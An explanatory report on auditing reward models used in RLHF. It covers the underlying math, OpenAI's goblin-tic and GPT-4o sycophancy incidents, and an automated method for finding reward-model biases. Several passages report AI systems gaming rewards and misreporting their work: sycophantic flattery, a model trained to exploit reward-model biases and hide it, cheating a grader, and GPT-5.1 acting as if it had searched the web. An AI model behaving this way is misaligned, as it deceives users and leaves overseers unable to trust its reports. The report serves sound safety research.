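# Automated auditing of reward models during AI development

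## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to audit one?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that should be higher for responses people would like better. Developers use these scores to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce high-scoring responses more often. A mistake in the scores can therefore become a recurring flaw in the finished chatbot's responses. Auditing a reward model means searching it systematically for such mistakes and producing findings that someone can act on. In an automated audit, software does most of the searching, often using other language models to suggest possible mistakes and test for them.

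Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that researchers have paid less attention to reward models than to the language models that come out of training. They compared ten leading open-weight reward models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found marked differences in the human values that the scores favour. They traced these differences to the language model each reward model was built from.

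### From preference data to release

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They use a reward model in the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's origins to both recent research and older ideas from economics, philosophy and optimal control.

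RLHF starts with comparisons. The developer collects two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. The annotator may be a paid worker, a user, or another language model, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model compare responses against a list of written principles. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert describes preference data as a proxy signal for something that is hard to define exactly.

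The developer then fits a reward model to the comparisons, usually by taking an existing language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a number. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

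Take one response with a score of 2.0 and another with a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that annotators will pick the first response about 82% of the time. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. Only differences carry meaning, and a score of 2.0 by itself tells an engineer nothing about whether the response is any good. (This is one reason why audits usually compare responses in pairs.)

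Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the whole dataset. For the pair above, this loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.70 if the annotator chose the second, so choices to which the model assigned low probability have the most influence on training. The procedure doesn't distinguish good reasons for a choice from bad ones, so if annotators pick longer answers because they look thorough, the model learns to give longer answers higher scores.

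The sigmoid follows from an assumption about how people choose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a primer on the same pipeline, models each choice as a comparison of two underlying values with random noise added. Gumbel noise gives Bradley–Terry, and other kinds of noise give other training objectives. A stronger assumption is that one number per response is enough to represent preferences. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem (1947) that a single utility function can represent any preferences that satisfy a few axioms, including completeness and transitivity. The lecture argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences change while people label, depend on framing, and are sometimes cyclic. Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and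 two-thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so the scores don't show that most annotators preferred one response in each pair.

The developer then uses the reward model to train a language model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. After further tests, the developer releases the policy to users, who normally never interact with the reward model.

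### How optimisation magnifies a small error

If the policy simply chased the score, it would soon drift into strange text on which the reward model has never seen a human judgement. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

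The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response has become than it was at the start. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states in compact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

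Under the optimal policy $\pi^*$, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities sum to one. This policy is optimal because the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

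Small faults in a reward model matter because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the reward. Suppose annotators see the same content as prose and as a bulleted list, and choose the list 60% of the time. A perfect Bradley–Terry fit gives lists an advantage of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points. A policy that initially writes lists half the time is then trained against this score. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes lists 60% of the time, matching the annotators' preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds grow by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, about 58, so the policy writes lists 98% of the time even though the reward model fits its data exactly.

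Real training only approximates this optimum. The policy also learns from the responses it produces, so if the reward model gives unduly high scores to text that the starting model almost never writes, that error may have no effect on training for the whole run.

A developer can also use a reward model without training the language model on it. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The reward model's errors still affect what users see. If 5% of responses contain some flaw, and the reward model scores responses with that flaw above all others, then best-of-16 would show users a flawed response $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%, of the time.

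Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Research on language models has documented several forms: flattery of the user's opinions, padding, and answers that become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Reward hacking is something a policy does, whereas a reward model bias is the scorer's consistent preference for some attribute that people would not want rewarded. The bias can exist before any policy has trained against the reward model, so an early audit has a chance to catch it.

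### Other ways to produce a score

Developers now use learned reward models mainly to assess qualities that require judgement, such as tone, helpfulness and the general feel of a conversation. Some differ from the description above because they write out an assessment before giving a verdict. This makes them similar to a judge model, which is a language model that developers use in place of human judgement to compare responses.

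Responses in mathematics and programming can be scored more directly. A programmatic verifier is ordinary code that checks whether the final answer equals the known one, or whether a submitted program passes a set of tests. It needs no preference data and has become the usual source of reward for training on problems with checkable answers. Rubric-based graders fall between preference-trained reward models and verifiers. A language model receives the response and a list of criteria (for a medical question, perhaps "mentions the maximum dose" and "advises seeing a doctor if symptoms persist"), marks each one, and returns a total. Developers began using rubrics more widely as they tried to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no single right answer, such as scientific explanation and long research reports.

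One training run may use several of these scorers. In the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, the last reinforcement-learning stage combined verifiers for reasoning problems with reward models for general requests, as Lambert describes. Each kind of scorer fails in its own way. A learned reward model reproduces its annotators' tastes. A rubric neither rewards nor penalises anything its author forgot to list. A verifier can check accurately whether a program passes the tests but fail to detect that it passed by cheating. Below, "grader" covers both verifiers and rubrics, and "training component" covers anything that shapes the training signal, including the preference data and the environments in which a policy is trained.

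### An audit compared with other checks

Developers already test reward models, mostly with benchmarks. RewardBench 2, which is widely used, pairs prompts with responses whose relative quality its makers have already decided, and measures how often the reward model scores the right response highest. This is useful for ranking models but much less useful for finding their faults, because an average over a fixed set of items cannot expose a fault that no item tests. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight reward model, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when two groups of researchers examined it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that it often scores a response higher when someone inserts redundant spaces between the words. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested it alongside four others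 and found that problems with length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence persist in high-quality reward models, along with less familiar problems such as sensitivity to the order of the answers.

Monitoring happens later, while the policy trains. Engineers watch the average reward and the KL distance from the starting model, and read samples. Successful training and reward hacking both raise the average reward, so someone has to judge the responses by a standard other than the reward itself to tell them apart. By then, the developer has already used computing time on the run.

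Developers can also wait and audit the finished model. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of people investigate a language model that had been trained to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a public copy for testing auditing techniques, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). This kind of audit has the advantage of examining the model that people will actually use, and it can catch faults from any source. But its findings describe behaviour, so a developer who learns that a model flatters its users still has to work out whether the cause lies in the preference data, the reward model, a grader or somewhere else.

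Auditing the reward model itself avoids that detective work, but it requires an outside standard for what deserves reward. A reward model that favours numbered steps in a how-to guide may be right to do so, and is biased only if people, on reflection, would not want the steps rewarded. Developers cannot ask people about each of thousands of comparisons, so Wang and colleagues used a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead. They then removed by hand any candidate bias that did not look undesirable to a human reader.

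### The proposal

In 2023, Nathan Lambert's Interconnects newsletter post *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* asked OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to give outside researchers access to its reward models. Lambert called the reward model the one part of the RLHF pipeline that outsiders had never been able to probe in any substantial way, although it filters everything that reaches the user.

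In February 2026 Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy published an auditing method meant for developers. A language model proposes possible biases, which are tested against the reward model's scores, and the best candidates go through further rounds of refinement. The researchers hope that lightweight, automated audits will "become a routine step in reward model development". The method is black-box, so it requires only the ability to submit text to the reward model and read back a score. It is lightweight at least in the sense that nobody has to train a policy first. The researchers also expect automatic audits of other components of model development to become cheaper and more effective.

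Whether that hope is reasonable depends first on whether the checks are valid. An audit that reports a bias towards extra spaces must have measured the effect of the spaces, rather than something else that changed with them. Wang and colleagues use language models to rewrite responses, adding or removing one attribute, and concede that this method cannot guarantee that nothing else changed. Their prompts were also synthetic and may not resemble what real users ask.

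Auditing also requires workable infrastructure. Calls to the judge model were the main expense, so Wang and colleagues tested only one family of reward models. They expect falling prices to ease this problem. Even so, a company that regularly retrains its reward model would have to repeat the audit each time, quickly enough to avoid delaying later stages of development.

Finally, developers who find a bias need a sound way to decide whether to repair the reward model, accept the fault or delay training. Some of the biases in the paper may never reach a policy, because they concern text that a policy is unlikely to write, and the researchers say it is hard to predict which ones will. The paper focuses on finding biases and leaves mitigating them to further research.

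## What happens when a faulty reward signal is found late?

OpenAI has published accounts of two faults that reached ChatGPT users through its reward signals. In one, its GPT-5 models mentioned goblins more and more often over several releases. In the other, a version of GPT-4o flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Both accounts are detailed enough for readers to consider which check could have found the fault before training, and whether anyone would have thought to run it.

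### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

As OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes, the company first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began looking into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT turned out to have risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was especially alarmed. (OpenAI gives only percentages, so it is hard to tell how rare the words were to begin with.)

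A few months later, employees and users noticed a much bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced it to a product feature. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and each one had its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a wise mentor who uses playful language to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere.

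The prompt explained some of the whimsy, but not why it increased with each release. OpenAI suspected the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions. Researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare responses the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses from the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out at once. It gave higher scores to the responses containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

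That figure shows how often the difference was positive, not how large it was, and OpenAI does not give the number of datasets. The comparison is also observational. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the scorer may have been rewarding playfulness in general. Scoring the same response with and without the goblin would show whether the goblin itself raised the score. The answer matters for repairing the reward, but less for what the policy learns, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring response more likely, including the goblins.

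### How the habit outlived its reward

OpenAI applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in responses written without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and described a feedback loop that could reinforce it. Developers often reuse responses from reinforcement learning in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. If the reward favours playful responses and some of these mention goblins, those mentions enter the fine-tuning data, and the model trained on it produces more of them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

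In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far a habit like this spreads. They fine-tuned small open models to say "goblin" under one system prompt, then measured how often the models used the word under others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B used it in 56% of responses under that prompt and 39% under the rest. With a playful-mentor prompt, much closer to Nerdy, the habit stayed mostly confined to the training prompt, where the rate was about 62 percentage points higher than elsewhere. When the researchers first taught a model the habit with no system prompt and then trained it again under a specific one, the average gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Some of that drop is expected, because the habit had already spread across prompts before the later training began.

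These results fit the idea that reused data caused much of the spread at OpenAI, although they come from imitation training on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, a very different setting from GPT-5.4. Reinforcement learning may also spread habits without any reused data. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model under a programmer prompt, using rewards from a grader it could cheat. After training, the model cheated in about 50% of responses under that prompt and in 54% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating.

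OpenAI retired the optional Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal for it and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 came several releases after the reward was introduced and never launched with a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing model behaviour and fixing problems at their root, but does not describe them.

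### Could anyone have found the goblins before training?

OpenAI ran its comparison on responses from a training run that had already happened, but the method doesn't need one. A developer can sample responses from the starting model under the Nerdy prompt, score them with the new reward, and see which attributes go with high scores. The formula for the optimal policy in the previous section shows what to measure. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that have some attribute $A$, and $p^*$ the share after ideal training. Then

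$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid A\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{not } A\big]}.$$

The attribute becomes more common exactly when the last fraction is greater than one. With a large $\beta$, this depends mostly on the difference in average scores. With a small $\beta$, the highest-scoring responses dominate both averages, so an attribute can spread even if responses that have it score no better on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a similar result for sycophancy, which increases when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses.

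The effect on a rare word can be large. If one response in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and the mention adds half a point to an otherwise typical score, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy mentions goblins in about 13% of its responses. An auditor who scored 10,000 samples before training would have only about ten that mention goblins. That might be enough to confirm a suspicion about the word, but it is weak evidence for identifying the word from among a whole vocabulary.

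Nobody had that suspicion. OpenAI found the word through complaints about something else and one researcher's memory of a few odd answers. No standard test for reward models would have included the word. An open-ended search could have listed every word over-represented in high-scoring responses, but the reward was meant to encourage playful nerdiness, so many of the listed words would have been appropriate.

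Even a search that found the goblins might not have flagged them as a problem. OpenAI itself calls a single "little goblin" harmless, even charming, and a person or judge model comparing two responses would have had little reason to mark it down. The problem was the repetition across thousands of conversations, which no single pair of responses can reveal. Wang and colleagues' method looks for attributes that the reward model scores highly and a judge model rates poorly, so it could have missed this one. Counting words during training and flagging any whose frequency was rising fast is a cruder check, but it would probably have worked better. It would have come after training began but before GPT-5.1 was released.

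### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The earlier incident was more serious and much shorter. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours.

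On 29 April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a much fuller account three days later. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

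An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it two points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer loses by 0.4 points. At 60%, it wins by 0.2, although neither signal has changed. Auditing each signal separately would produce the same findings in both cases, so the developer also has to audit the weighted sum that the policy will train on.

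OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, saying that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the direct test. The signal is a likely cause, but the evidence is weaker than for the Nerdy reward, where OpenAI could at least show the scores.

The update went through most of OpenAI's usual checks before launch. The offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the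 good results and decided to launch, a decision it later said was wrong.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, then checked, among other things, whether it earned them. Users' approval can also be misleading. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. People who received validating advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they reported preferring and trusting the validating assistants more.

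Journalists later reported a sharper internal disagreement. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times investigation, gives the update's internal name as HH. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both versions may be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but OpenAI's account alone gives the impression that the testers had only a vague feeling. Software developer and blogger Willison (2025), who had only that account to go on, thought the biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts.

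### A known fault that no test covered

Researchers had already named and studied sycophancy, unlike the goblins. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that responses matching a user's stated view often earn higher preference ratings, and that optimising for these ratings can make responses less truthful. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made that work part of the release process. No one had both the job of checking for sycophancy and the power to stop a launch if the model failed the check.

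The check would not have been difficult. A developer could collect questions in which the user is mistaken, write one answer that agrees and one that corrects the mistake, and compare their scores under the thumbs signal alone and then under the full combination. The choice of questions matters a great deal, though, as a study of three public preference datasets by researchers at Meta shows. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each response validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. They then measured how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one.

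| Dataset | Who chose the responses | Gap over all claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open platform | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Of these datasets, Chatbot Arena most resembles thumbs ratings, because real users vote for the response they like. Its overall gap is modest, and some of it comes from cases where agreeing with the user was right. But among claims about morals or relationships that were wrong, the gap is nearly three times as large. It also grows with the stakes, from 7.8% for low-stakes claims to 16.3% for high-stakes ones. A developer who looked only at the average could have concluded that such data was nearly harmless. OpenAI's ratings may differ from Chatbot Arena's votes, and Bhattacharjee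 and colleagues used an automated grader that matched human labels about 92% of the time.

OpenAI changed its release process after the rollback. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early. Nearly all of these measures apply to a finished model, after the developer has paid for the training. The main exception is that OpenAI, in its first post, promised to revise how it collects and weights user feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more. Neither post mentions testing the reward signals before training, and the goblins appeared about six months later.

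### What two cases can show about frequency

The two accounts show that faulty reward signals can reach users even at a leading company that runs many tests, but not how often this happens. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year and withdrew one update. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the others had unnoticed faults, or how many reward signals it tried and discarded.

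Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Anyone could notice these two faults without special tools, and one was funny. Users would find it much harder to spot a reward error that made answers about drug doses slightly less careful, so such errors are probably under-represented. The sample may also be biased in the other direction if developers find most reward faults early, fix them quietly, and write up only the memorable exceptions.

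OpenAI has since tried to count misbehaviour in its deployed models more systematically. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They knew of only one significant new form of misalignment in that traffic, which they call calculator hacking, where GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. According to a passage from OpenAI quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a bug in training had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The researchers took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.1 write the next response, and ran an automated audit on the results. In this retrospective test, the audit would have found the behaviour before release without anyone specifying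 it in advance. That is encouraging for open-ended searches, although it is a single success with a fairly common behaviour.

The low count of one new fault in four deployments leaves out the goblins, presumably because a verbal tic is not misalignment, though mentions of them were increasing in the same product over the same months. Any estimate of frequency depends on what the developer counts as a fault. Estimates can be far off even for a behaviour with an agreed definition. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

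## How can an automated search find biases that nobody has named?

Most tests of a reward model start with a bias that somebody already suspects, such as favouring long answers or flattery. Nobody had suspected goblins, or the redundant spaces that often raise scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues discovered the effect of the spaces by having a language model suggest possible biases.

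### Where the suspicions come from

The researchers wrote one-line summaries of 20 topics and generated a set of user prompts from each. The topics include Python debugging, medical advice, workplace emails and the meaning of dreams. Some are deliberately difficult, such as users who want a conspiracy theory confirmed or who ask about plausible events that never happened. The search runs separately on each topic.

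Six language models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then receives several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and has to name specific features that separate the two ends of the list. The researchers first invert the scores by subtracting each one from the highest in its group, so the answers the reward model rated best have the lowest numbers. They then ask what the low-scoring answers have in common. This makes the language model look for faults that the reward model may reward, whereas if asked to explain high scores, it would probably list virtues such as clarity. After merging near-duplicates, the software keeps 64 candidate attributes for the topic.

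### A definition of bias that software can measure

A proposal such as "quotes an official without a source" is only a guess from a handful of examples. To test it, a language model edits responses so that they have the attribute $A$ and differ as little as possible otherwise. Write $f_{A=1}(y)$ for response $y$ with the attribute and $f_{A=0}(y)$ for the same response without it. The reward model's bias strength is the average difference in score,

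$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[r(x, f_{A=1}(y)) - r(x, f_{A=0}(y))\big],$$

and $J(A)$ is the judge's win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge model prefers the version with the attribute. Wang and colleagues call $A$ a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that the attribute raises the score on average while the judge usually thinks it makes the response worse.

A simpler definition would compare the average score of natural responses that have the attribute with the average score of those that don't, as OpenAI did for goblins. The researchers give this version in an appendix but don't use it, because responses with an unusual attribute may be too rare to sample. Editing responses avoids that problem. It also separates the attribute from whatever usually accompanies it, as long as the edit changes nothing else.

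In practice, the software edits responses only to add the attribute. Most sampled responses already lack it, so the original serves as $f_{A=0}(y)$. The rewriting model is instructed to preserve length, style and tone, and to leave existing mistakes or harmful content alone unless the attribute requires a change.

### How triple spaces emerged

In each round of the search, the reward model first scores edited responses for every candidate on a small batch of prompts (16 in the first round, 32 afterwards). The software then discards up to 40% of the candidates, starting with those with the lowest $R(A)$. The judge, whose calls cost more, evaluates only the remaining candidates, and the software discards up to 30% of these, starting with those with the highest $J(A)$.

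The software then selects 16 candidates near the Pareto frontier. A candidate lies on this frontier if no other has both a higher $R(A)$ and a lower $J(A)$. If the frontier has fewer than 16 members, the software selects them all, finds the frontier of the remaining candidates, and repeats this until it has enough. A language model is given each selected candidate's history and the rest of the population, and writes four variations on the candidate. The old and new attributes then compete in the next round. Five rounds test 320 attributes per topic, and at most ten remain at the end.

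One of the results, "triple spaces between words", came from the topic of political opinions. Its line of descent looked like this:

| Step | $R(A)$: effect on the score | $J(A)$: judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | +0.41 | 0.03 |

At steps 0 and 1 the reward model seemed to give lower scores to responses with the attribute, so neither ancestor was a bias by the definition above. A search that kept only confirmed biases would have discarded both. They survived because the first filter removes only the bottom 40%, and because an attribute that the judge never prefers is hard to improve on when attributes are compared by the judge's preferences. Two steps later, a descendant raised the reward model's score, and the judge still rejected it in almost every comparison.

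The individual estimates are rough. The final test used about 250 pairs per rewriting model, and the measured effect of triple spaces had a margin of error of about 0.3 points for two of the three models. With 32 pairs the margin would be closer to 0.85, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.41 may be just noise. The search still works with such rough estimates because it retests whatever it keeps.

The final test used three rewriting models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in case one of them had changed something besides the attribute. The researchers wanted an effect that at least two rewriters agreed on, so they ignored the smallest of the three p-values, doubled the second smallest, and multiplied the result by 17, the number of biases tested. Multiplying by 17 is a Bonferroni correction, which compensates for the higher chance of a false positive when testing many hypotheses. An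 attribute passed if the corrected value was below 0.01 for both the reward model and the judge. For example, a second-smallest p-value of 0.0002 would meet the threshold, with a corrected value of 0.0068.

### What the search found

Seventeen candidates from 7 of the 20 topics reached this test, and 10 passed it for both the reward model and the judge. The ranges below cover the three rewriters.

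| Attribute added to the response | Topic | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation from a named official, without a citation | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Brief explanations of technical terms in brackets | AI consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| Claim to learn continuously from interactions | AI consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Opening that promises objective analysis without bias | Political opinions | 1.16 to 1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 |
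| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 |
| Praise for the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | 0.24 to 1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Encouragement to gather more evidence | Conspiracy theories | −0.17 to 2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
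| Checklist for reporting the behaviour to a platform or the police | Unethical requests | 0.58 to 2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
| Mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

The correction covers only the 17 finalists, but the search could have returned up to 200 attributes, ten for each of 20 topics. Multiplying the p-values by 200 instead of 17 would leave eight of the ten listed attributes significant, dropping the praise for vigilance and the reporting checklist.

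Some of these biases are plainly faults. A reward model that adds 1.2 points for an invented quotation trains the policy to make up evidence. In a separate case study, Wang and colleagues looked at hallucination (the confident invention of facts) more generally and found that responses with hallucinated detail scored 2.52 points higher on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap predicts that annotators would choose the hallucinated version about 93% of the time, but the judge chose it about 16% of the time.

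Other findings are harder to judge. Explaining a technical term in brackets is often good writing. The result looks bad mainly because the rewriter overdid it, adding "(software algorithm)" after "computer program" for a user who had asked a simple question about the chatbot's sense of self. The finding shows that Skywork's model fails to penalise clumsy explanations, which is a narrower fault than a general bias towards explaining things.

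Wang and colleagues tested the triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect ranged from +2.37 points for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, and it was positive on 13 topics and negative on seven. The average across the 20 is about 0.07 points, so an audit that pooled all the prompts would have reported that spacing doesn't affect this reward model's scores and missed the strong preference that the topic-by-topic search found.

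Ending a Python answer with the exact phrase "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, but the judge showed no preference (0.50), so this candidate doesn't meet the definition of a bias. Yet a policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of that ending by $e^{9}$, or about 8,000, and most answers would soon end with it. The goblins were the same kind of fault, harmless in each instance but a problem when repeated. To catch verbal tics, a developer should therefore keep attributes that have a high $R(A)$ and a neutral judge result, as well as those the judge rated as worse.

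### How thorough is the search?

Wang and colleagues compared three searches, each with a budget of 320 attributes per topic: five rounds with four variations per attribute, three rounds with eight, and a test of all 320 at once without refinement. The five-round search did best and the one without refinement did worst, both on a plot of $R(A)$ against $J(A)$ and on a summary measure that discounts near-duplicates. But they ran each configuration only once, because of the cost, and only six topics produced attributes that passed the final filter. They say firm conclusions would need more runs.

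Their abstracts differ in how strongly they state the result of this comparison. In the abstract listed for the ICML 2026 conference, Wang and colleagues repeat the claims from their February abstract, including that evolutionary iteration outperforms a flat search, and add a summary for lay readers. In the abstract listed for ICLR 2026, they write only that iteration "provides benefits", which is closer to what a single run can support.

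The list of finalists offers some indirect evidence that iteration helps. Triple spaces appeared in 0.0% of the sampled responses, as did four of the other 16 attributes, including "Hope this helps!". The language model that proposes attributes probably didn't find these in the samples, so repeated variation seems to have moved the search beyond its starting text. However, because these attributes are so rare, it is doubtful that a policy would ever learn some of these biases.

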